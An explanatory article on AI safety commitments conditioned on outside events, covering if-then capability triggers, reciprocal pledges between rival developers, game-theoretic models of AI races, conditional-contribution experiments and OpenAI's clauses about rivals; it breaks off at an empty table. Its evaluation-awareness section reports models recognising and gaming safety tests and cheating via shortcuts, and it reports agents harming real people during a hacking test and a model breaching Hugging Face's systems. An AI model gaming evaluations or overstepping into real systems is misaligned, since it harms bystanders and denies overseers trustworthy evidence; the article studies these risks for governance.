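# AI safety commitments triggered by outside events

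## Safety promises that depend on outside events

A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) can make its safety promises conditional. It might promise to add safeguards before releasing a model if tests show that the model has dangerous abilities, or to slow down if its rivals do. The company can check the first condition by examining its own model, but to check the second it has to learn what other companies are doing, and it controls none of them.

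Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These three each publish a safety framework, a document setting out which risks the developer tests for and what it will do about them. The promises in these frameworks have mostly depended on the developer's own tests, though some depend on what rivals do as well. A promise can also depend on an accident or a new law.

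### The parts of a conditional promise

Any conditional promise has a trigger, the condition that brings it into force, and a response, the action the party then takes. It also needs an arbiter, who decides whether the trigger has occurred. If the promise names no arbiter, the party that made it decides. If the response is a pause or a restriction, the promise should also have a restart condition, which must be met before normal work resumes.

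The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, went through most of this sequence in 2026. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people who had nothing to do with the task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to three changes before resuming: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. On October 1 it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the changes and could resume most testing. The incident was the trigger, the pause was the response, the three changes were the restart condition, and the institute was its own arbiter. It decided to pause only after the incident, so nobody could have counted on the pause beforehand.

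### Promises that depend on a developer's own tests

AI safety promises usually have a capability trigger, meaning they apply when tests show that the developer's own model can do something dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it came up with the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year.

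Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR, explained its general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger, or "tripwire", is a model's ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise.

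The response in the example allows the developer to release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and to store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

Testing whether a model has reached the tripwire is harder than defining the tripwire. The ideal experiment would ask novices to build the weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run it. Testers instead use laboratory tasks with harmless organisms, or question sets that are easier than building the weapon. A model that fails the easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but passing them doesn't show whether it is close. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer and acting when the dangerous ability seems near.

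Part of the appeal was political. People who expected dangerous AI soon could support such a promise because it would soon require real safeguards, while sceptics could support it because they expected it to require little beyond the testing. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this sort at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Legislators had also adopted the idea. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

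Over the same years, the triggers came to depend more on judgment. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July 2026, shows how much judgment a trigger can now involve in its threshold for AI that automates research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. "Double" means two years' progress in one, so if the baseline were a ninefold gain each year, the doubled pace would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

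The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Anthropic revised it in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Outside events are hard to judge, as later sections show, but they should be compared with capability triggers as they exist now, which already leave a great deal to the developer's discretion.

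### Kinds of external trigger

An external trigger is an event outside the developer: a rival's release, a rival's restraint, an accident, or a law or government decision. A loosening clause lets a party lower its safeguards when the trigger occurs, while a tightening clause obliges it to raise them or slow down.

| Outside event | Loosening clause | Tightening clause |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's release | The developer may drop a safeguard that a rival's comparable model lacks | The developer must match a safeguard that works better than its own |
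| A rival's restraint | No obvious use | The developer slows down if named rivals do |
| An accident | No obvious use | The developer stops similar work until it has fixed the cause |
| A law or government decision | A voluntary promise lapses once a law covers the same ground | A costly measure begins once a law binds rivals too |

A tightening clause that depends on rivals' restraint is a reciprocal pledge, in which one party's response can trigger another's. If two developers each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their word without either of them stopping. AI Lab Watch, a site that scores AI companies on safety, recommended such pledges for measures that would be costly and ineffective if only one company took them. It also advised companies to explain what would assure them that the others were taking part.

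Clauses that let developers loosen their commitments are nearly as old as the frameworks. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky suggested an "escape clause" under which a developer could stop honouring its commitments if someone who had made none was close to building a more capable model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include the largest developers, describes how several of them accounted for rivals' actions in their frameworks. Google reserved the right to adopt its own protocols only if others adopted similar ones. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards after a rival's release, subject to conditions, and Anthropic's policy at the time had a comparable provision.

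### Total risk and marginal risk

Developers tie their safety promises to outside events mainly because the danger to the public depends on what all of them do. Anthropic gave this as its reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. It expects this danger but says it has not yet arisen. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

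This reasoning relies on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists, including rivals' released models. The alternative is to measure risk against a fixed date. OpenAI's framework, for example, compares a model's help to novice weapon-makers with that of the tools available in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum sees problems with both methods. A fixed baseline may become unsustainable for a developer if its competitors ignore it. Marginal risk uses a moving baseline, which permits "risk creep", in which many small additions pile up. If each model could add up to one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, ten releases that each added 0.9 points would all comply, but together they would raise the chance by nine points.

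The main objection to outward-looking promises, and especially to loosening clauses, is that a rival's carelessness does not make a developer's own model less dangerous. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of danger. Suppose two equally capable models have no safeguards, and each creates a 5 percent chance of disaster on its own. If the danger is that a terrorist will use one of them, and either would serve equally well, releasing the second adds almost no risk because the terrorist could already use the first. But if the danger is that a model will itself escape control, each model is a separate hazard. Assuming the two risks are independent, the combined chance of disaster is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or 9.75 percent, nearly double the chance from one model. A rival's recklessness can therefore be a fair argument for relaxing some protections against misuse, but it is a poor argument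 for relaxing protections against a system's own behaviour.

Comparing a model's risk with that of rivals' models can mislead even for misuse, because those models are seldom perfect substitutes and a developer has an interest in finding that they are. Anthropic partly accepts this objection and promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

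### When models recognise tests

Another reason to look beyond a developer's own tests is that a capability trigger works only if the tests show what the model can do, and models increasingly recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In 96 percent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure.

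That figure counts how often the question came up, not how often the answer changed what the model did. Still, the change from slightly older systems is large. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 could tell the institute's simulated coding tasks from real use at close to chance accuracy. The trend extends to Chinese models, which went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

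The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a stricter measure from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, against 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that awareness can improve behaviour. The task tempted models to cheat by taking a shortcut. When peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor,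 Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

By contrast, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation moved its results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved them substantially in the other. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line disclosed the subject of the test as well as its existence. If so, models guessing what the tester wants is a bigger worry than models noticing a test.

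Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident behind UK AISI's pause. In replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons this way. A clean result deserves less confidence, yet developers rely on clean results to conclude that a trigger has not occurred. The findings in this section mostly concern how models behave, whereas a capability trigger depends on what models can do. A model that hid an ability would defeat the trigger, though none of these studies shows that happening.

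Doubts about safety tests are a reason to add clauses that tighten safeguards in response to evidence from outside a developer's own tests, such as an accident in real use. The same doubts weaken the case for clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards when a rival does, because the developer cannot be sure how dangerous its own model is and probably knows even less about the rival's.

### Combining the two kinds of trigger

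A promise can combine both kinds of trigger in different ways. If a developer must slow down when its model is dangerous *or* a serious accident occurs, an accident can trigger the slowdown even if tests missed the danger. If it must slow down only when its model is dangerous *and* its rivals are holding back, the promise will apply less often than it would with either condition alone. Under Karnofsky's escape clause, the capability trigger applies *unless* a rival is close to overtaking. The strongest of Anthropic's current commitments on competitors are "and" promises, which require both a highly capable model and evidence about other developers.

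## When a conditional promise changes what rivals do

A developer that promises to slow down if its rivals do is trying to influence them. Whether it succeeds depends on what they would gain by racing, whether they believe the promise, and how soon anyone would notice a breach. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can separate these questions. A small example covers most of them.

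Two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. The points in the table stand for everything each developer cares about, including profit and safety.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3 each | Developer 0, rival 4 |
| Developer races | Developer 4, rival 0 | 1 each |

Racing earns a developer 4 points instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Each developer therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more detailed model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In that model, firms race above a critical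 market size even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

Suppose one developer promises to hold back whatever happens. Its rival then gets 3 by holding back or 4 by racing, so it races, and the developer gets 0. Without the promise, the developer would have got 1.

In a reciprocal pledge, the developer promises to hold back if the rival does and to race if the rival races. A rival that believes this can no longer expect to race alone and get a payoff of 4. It gets 3 by holding back or 1 by racing, so self-interest is enough to make it hold back.

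However, the rival has to believe two things. It must trust the developer not to take the 4 points for itself once the rival has held back. It must also expect the developer to respond to racing with racing, before the rival has secured the gains from racing alone. OpenAI's clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards after a rival's release is weaker on the second point, because it permits a response without promising one.

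The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a party can gain by limiting its own choices. He also observed that a promise requires a sacrifice from its maker when it works, while a threat requires one when it fails. A reciprocal pledge contains both a promise and a threat. If it works, the developer forgoes the extra point it could have gained by racing alone. If it fails, the developer has to join a race it wanted to prevent, and the public bears part of the harm.

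### When only trust is missing

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company races even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. In an assurance game, a company does best by holding back if its rival does too, so it races only if it doesn't trust the rival to hold back.

The example becomes an assurance game if the companies come to see racing as more dangerous. Suppose that when either or both race, the expected harm lowers each company's payoff by a further 2 points. If both hold back, each still gets 3. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets −2. If both race, each gets −1. A company should then hold back if it expects its rival to do so, because 3 is more than 2, but should still race if it expects its rival to race, because −1 is better than −2.

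If the chance that the rival holds back is p, then holding back is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) and racing is worth 2p − (1 − p), so holding back is better once p is above one half. More generally, if racing lowers everyone's payoff by an extra x points, a company needs to believe that its rival will hold back with a probability of at least 1/x. A 25 percent chance is enough when x is 4. When x is below 1, no amount of trust is enough, and the companies are back in the prisoner's dilemma. Shared evidence of danger can therefore greatly reduce the need for a pledge.

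A simple announcement may have less effect. A company that intends to race gets 2 instead of −1 if its rival holds back, so it has reason to make the same announcement as an honest company. Oechssler (2026) notes in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* that "cheap talk", meaning statements with no direct effect on payoffs, has no value in theory in games of this type. In experiments, it has still helped people coordinate, though less well when the players' positions differ, as those of AI developers usually do.

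Writers on AI disagree about which of these games is being played. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that the answer depends on a few quantities. They model two countries deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the countries see a catastrophe as only moderately bad, the only stable outcome is a race, especially when they are closely matched. If they see it as worse, both prefer a joint pause but each fears being the only one to stop. If they see it as worse still, each pauses whatever the other does. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's prize is smaller or when it is less certain who would win. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause currently looks limited but is growing.

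They also describe a case in which the leader prefers to pause and the laggard prefers to race. A reciprocal pledge by the leader would probably achieve little there, because the laggard can see that the leader does not want to race and so has little reason to fear the leader's threat to race.

The same difficulty can arise between equals. The calculation above assumes that a second racer adds no danger. That assumption is less plausible for models escaping control than for misuse. If a second racer adds more than 1 point of expected harm, a company whose rival races does better by holding back, so its threat to race is no longer believable. A company that has told the public that racing could be catastrophic may have trouble convincing rivals that it would race too.

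### Repeated rounds and late discovery

Developers release models repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did earlier. Let d be what a point in the next round is worth to a company now, such as 0.9 of a point. Impatience lowers d, and so does any chance that the contest will end. Suppose both companies hold back until one finds the other cheating, then both race permanently, a strategy economists call a grim trigger. Suppose also that a cheater races alone for k rounds before its rival finds out.

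Holding back forever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − d). Cheating brings 4 points a round for k rounds and 1 point a round after that, which is worth (4 − 3dᵏ) ÷ (1 − d). Holding back is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4 − 3dᵏ, which simplifies to dᵏ ≥ 1/3. Since dᵏ is the weight the cheater puts on the round in which its rival responds, restraint lasts only if that round matters to it at least a third as much as the present one.

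| Rounds before discovery (k) | Lowest d that sustains restraint | Lowest d with a 5% false alarm each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The formula also gives the longest delay at which a company with a given level of patience will still show restraint. That delay is ten rounds when d is 0.9 but only one round when d is 0.5.

The last column of the table allows for mistakes. In each round, an innocent developer has a 5 percent chance of appearing to have cheated, which ends cooperation for good. The thresholds rise only slightly, because each later round now counts for 95 percent of what it did before. The larger effect is that cooperation lasts only 20 rounds on average (1 ÷ 0.05) and is slightly more likely than not to have collapsed by the end of the fourteenth, even though nobody has cheated.

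A restart condition limits this damage by having the developers race for only one round after an alarm and then resume holding back. If cheating is discovered after one round, the cheater gains 1 point and loses 2 in the next round, so the threat works if d is at least 0.5, or about 0.54 with the false alarms included. Each developer now loses 2 points after an alarm instead of all future cooperation, but this more lenient threat works only if developers are more patient than the grim trigger required.

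Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied a related problem in trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments sometimes face a surge of domestic pressure to protect an industry, and a rigid agreement may break the first time this happens. An escape clause lets a government break the rules temporarily, but Rosendorff and Milner found that using it must carry a penalty. In the example, racing alone normally gains a developer 1 point, so a penalty of 2 points would stop routine use of the clause. If racing alone were unexpectedly worth 8 points in some round, the developer would gain 5 points before the penalty, so it would accept the penalty and return to the agreement afterwards. If the penalty were too high, it would abandon the agreement.

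Meeting these thresholds makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If two developers both expect a race, they will race at any value of d. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) cites laboratory research by the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette showing that people often fail to cooperate in repeated games even when cooperation could be stable. Whether they cooperate depends heavily on their experience and their beliefs about the other player.

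### Leads that nobody can reverse

Everything so far assumes that a rival can still punish a cheater after finding out. That may not hold for AI, where a lead might become decisive, for example through recursive self-improvement. Let w be the chance that, by the time of discovery, the cheater is far enough ahead to keep getting 4 points a round whatever its rival does. Restraint then requires dᵏ × (1 − w) to be at least 1/3. If w is one half and discovery takes one round, d must be at least 0.67 instead of 0.33. If w is more than two-thirds, no amount of patience is enough, because the punishment would probably come too late to matter.

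In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar limit in a richer model. Two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low enough, firms earn more by racing together than by keeping pace with safety research together, so the threat of a race deters neither firm. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint can be stable. At high risk, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

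In the middle range, even a small loss of profit can prevent restraint. In one example, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. It would have earned 0.3448 by racing from the start. Slowing down alone therefore reduces its profit by only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough to make a firm that cares only about profit choose to race.

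Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide their progress until they deploy a model. In the middle range, the threat of a race now restrains both firms only if models stay hidden for less than a certain time. If models stay hidden longer, a firm can build a secret lead that it keeps even after its rival starts racing too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress earlier, perhaps through an outside evaluator working inside the company.

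Better monitoring may not help at the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which the winner takes nearly everything. In the model, verification slows the race during development but adds instability at the final "breakout" stage. A developer that expects no control over the outcome if it comes second may accept even a small chance of controlling it by coming first.

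### Information about rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can give up safety precautions to go faster. It concludes that extra teams and extra enmity between them can raise the danger, and that the danger also rises as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that can see it is only slightly behind knows that a small cut in safety might let it win.

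This need not contradict the finding that secrecy undermines restraint, because the models concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger comes from teams knowing how far their rivals have got. Teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other afterwards, so they have no use for evidence that a rival is keeping its word. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, and a reciprocal pledge needs that evidence. In practice it may be hard to provide it without revealing progress too, since an inspector who can confirm that a company has slowed down will usually learn how far it has got.

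In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can stop for good but can't slow down. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out very slowly, both may race forever, which in this model makes disaster certain. If they find out fairly quickly, both eventually stop, but even then each would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

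The result also depends on trust. Each firm in *Racing to Ruin* may suspect that its rival will never be willing to stop. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. When it is high, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels either outcome is possible, and faster detection can at first make things worse, because firms lose less by waiting for proof. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. A pledge to stop once others have stopped encourages this waiting. Firms can avoid it by pledging to stop on an agreed date, provided that the others have also signed up, because then no firm can wait for another to stop first.

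### Promises that take effect together

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how conditional promises could work even in a single round, with no later chance to punish a cheater. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. Suppose both submit a program that holds back if the other program is identical and races if it is not. Both hold back and earn 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a program that races and can earn at most 1, so neither has a reason to change its program.

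Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet extended the idea in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). If two players can choose from a wide enough range of conditional commitments, they can reach any achievable combination of average payoffs that gives each at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. In the example, a developer can always secure 1 point by racing, so the possible outcomes include an agreement worth 3 points to each developer, a lopsided one worth 3.5 to one and 1.5 to the other, and no restraint at all. Binding conditional promises therefore make cooperation possible, but the companies must still settle which bargain they want.

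Both results assume that each party can read the other's commitment exactly and that the commitment then takes effect automatically. A safety framework that a company can interpret and rewrite on its own is far from meeting these conditions.

### Experiments with conditional offers

Economists at Heidelberg University tested a simpler device of this kind on people. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, recruited 195 subjects, mostly students, and put them in groups of five that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, every subject received 10 points and either kept them or put them into a common project. Each contribution gave each of the five members 6 points, so each member got 30 points if everyone contributed and 10 if nobody did. But a contributor gave up 10 points and got only 6 back, so a selfish subject would always do better by keeping the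 points.

In some groups, subjects chose whether to contribute. In the others, each subject named a condition, such as "I will contribute if at least three others do". A computer then found the largest set of contributors that satisfied everyone's conditions and collected their points automatically. Choosing the largest set matters when, for example, all five subjects offer to contribute only if the other four do. Their conditions allow either five contributions or none, and the computer selects five. Two developers that each promise to stop once the other has stopped are in the same position, but they have no one to select the outcome in which both stop.

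Contribution rates were similar in the early rounds, but over the last ten they averaged 93 percent with conditional offers and 60 percent with simple choices. In a second version, each subject had a 20 percent chance of getting no benefit from the project, and the others did not know who was affected. Among those who did benefit, the rates were 81 percent with conditional offers and 53 percent with simple choices. Cooperation in this version fell sharply at the end, partly because some subjects tried to free-ride by withholding contributions that the others' offers depended on, which brought all contributions down.

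Later studies mostly support the result. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, reported significantly higher contributions with conditional offers. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, let subjects choose how much to give and make two offers at once, each stating a contribution and the group total it depended on. When subjects knew each other's preferences, almost 80 percent of outcomes were efficient, meaning that no change could have helped one person without hurting another. Simple voluntary giving did as well as conditional offers when subjects lacked that knowledge. This exception matters because AI developers know little about how much their rivals value restraint.

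Oechssler cites a 2025 experiment by Casari and colleagues in which the mechanism worked in groups of up to 15, more than the number of frontier AI companies. A variant also worked in a fundraiser for Ukraine that raised more than €60,000. Each person promised to give a certain number of euros if at least that many people promised to give at least as much.

None of these experiments involved a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran an online race experiment with 338 participants matched in pairs. In each round, players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Unsafe paid more immediately and moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but it raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out a winner's earnings. Players could not make pledges, but they reacted to each other's choices. Among players who were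 level with their rival and had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds of choosing Unsafe were between 84 and 90 percent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

This suggests that people do race when a rival races, as a reciprocal pledge threatens to do. It also shows how one unsafe choice might spread. But the finding came from exploratory analysis, and the researchers caution that it does not establish cause. They did not find the effects they had set out to test. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often people chose Unsafe.

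The stakes in such studies are tiny. In the Heidelberg experiment, a subject who kept the points gained 4 points a round, worth 10 cents, and the average subject earned €11.55 in total. Experiments this small can show whether people understand a rule and whether its incentives push them in the expected direction. If conditional offers had confused the students or failed with only 10 cents at stake, they would be a poor model for companies. Their success is much weaker evidence of how a company would behave with billions of dollars at stake.

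Companies may also be less generous than students, many of whom contributed even when it was against their interest. That would hurt voluntary promises more than conditional ones, which rely less on generosity. Enforcement is a bigger difference, because the computer carried out every offer. No subject could promise to contribute and then keep the points, or build up a lead that the others couldn't reverse. Where no central authority can enforce promises, Oechssler suggests that the parties bind themselves, governments through national laws and parties to smaller agreements through contracts or refundable deposits.

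## OpenAI's two clauses about rivals

OpenAI has published two clauses about rivals, one that tightens its safety commitments and one that loosens them. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI first. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its own safeguards if a rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

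### The promise to help a rival

The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. When OpenAI wrote it, it worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI planned to settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

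Unlike a reciprocal pledge, this promise does not depend on the rival slowing down, so it avoids the deadlock in which two developers each wait for the other to stop. If both had made OpenAI's promise, the one behind would stop and help the one ahead, provided they agreed on which was ahead. A leader that expected help would have less reason to neglect safety, and a company that wanted help would have a reason to be careful, or at least to look careful. But the prospect of a rival's help also makes the lead more valuable, which could speed up the earlier part of the race.

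The Charter names no arbiter, so OpenAI would judge whether a project was careful enough and close enough to AGI, although the other project would presumably have a say in any agreement. The example trigger is a forecast, so two experts with the same evidence might put the chance of success at 40 and 60 percent, and only the second would conclude that OpenAI had to stop competing. OpenAI would also need to know about the rival's unreleased work. The Charter has no condition for resuming competition if the project stalls or becomes careless after OpenAI joins it.

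It is unclear whether the promise still stands. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles had dropped it, but the Charter on OpenAI's website still included the clause in August 2026. Euronews suggested that a blog post by Sam Altman, the chief executive, might explain why OpenAI was putting less emphasis on AGI. Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and wanted to share the technology broadly so that no one would have the ring. That view fits badly with a promise to put two leading developers behind one project. OpenAI's 2026 call for coordinated slowing, covered in a later section, is a separate proposal.

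### The permission to lower safeguards

The Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and must already have them while it develops a Critical one.

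The clause applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a system could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. The company may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, on four conditions.

OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has such a system and lacks comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the new version, mentions only released systems. The framework itself also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, which OpenAI would find much harder to examine.

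OpenAI must also judge that the change would not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk of severe harm. It gives no number for a meaningful increase and does not specify whether to measure the increase from the level of risk before or after the rival acted.

A third condition is that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment. This is the easiest condition for outsiders to check, but the framework sets no deadline for the announcement.

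Finally, to avoid a race to the bottom, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to show that they are. The wording specifies no margin, so slightly more protective safeguards would satisfy it.

The people who decide whether to apply the clause all work for OpenAI or sit on its board. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If the rival later improved its safeguards, the clause would not oblige OpenAI to restore its own. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when the framework came out.

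OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers rivals when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It looks at the risk already created by other companies' models and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The four conditions do not apply to this judgment, so the group could accept a weaker safeguard partly because of what rivals had done, and OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment. The framework does not specify how much weight the group should give this factor.

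Both of OpenAI's clauses depend on its opinion of a rival's safety. The Charter's promise to give up the race and help a rival applies only if OpenAI judges that rival careful. OpenAI would have to judge a rival careless before it could use the framework's permission to lower its own safeguards, which could save it money and time. A company that judged its rivals a little too harshly would therefore help them too rarely and lower its safeguards too often.

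### The loosening clause in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It has no clause about rivals' safeguards. It works alongside the older document, which OpenAI (2026) still called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. If OpenAI used the loosening clause, it would still have to follow the newer framework, under which it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels.

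OpenAI may make larger changes to its Preparedness Framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was early evidence that another, Astra, had Critical cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the planned change a rewrite.

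In the April 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. But when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra had reached that level, it still linked to the April 2025 version. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) used the same three categories of capability. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December, so the clause still seems to be in force.

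OpenAI is not known to have used the loosening clause. Any use would require a public acknowledgement, so the lack of one is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not invoked it. It is much weaker evidence about the less visible judgments of the Safety Advisory Group. When OpenAI released Astra, it reported in its *Safety overview* that it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. In August, OpenAI estimated that one of the new measures, expanded monitoring, used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A burden like this could tempt a company to use a loosening clause, but OpenAI accepted it in this case.

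### Similar provisions at other companies

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found at least six companies whose frameworks refer to rivals' models explicitly or implicitly. Their analysis, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, was written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research group in London. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies were Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The table describes these four companies' provisions as of October 2025, though they may have changed since.

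| Company | Provision in October 2025 | What another company's model could change |
|---|---|---|
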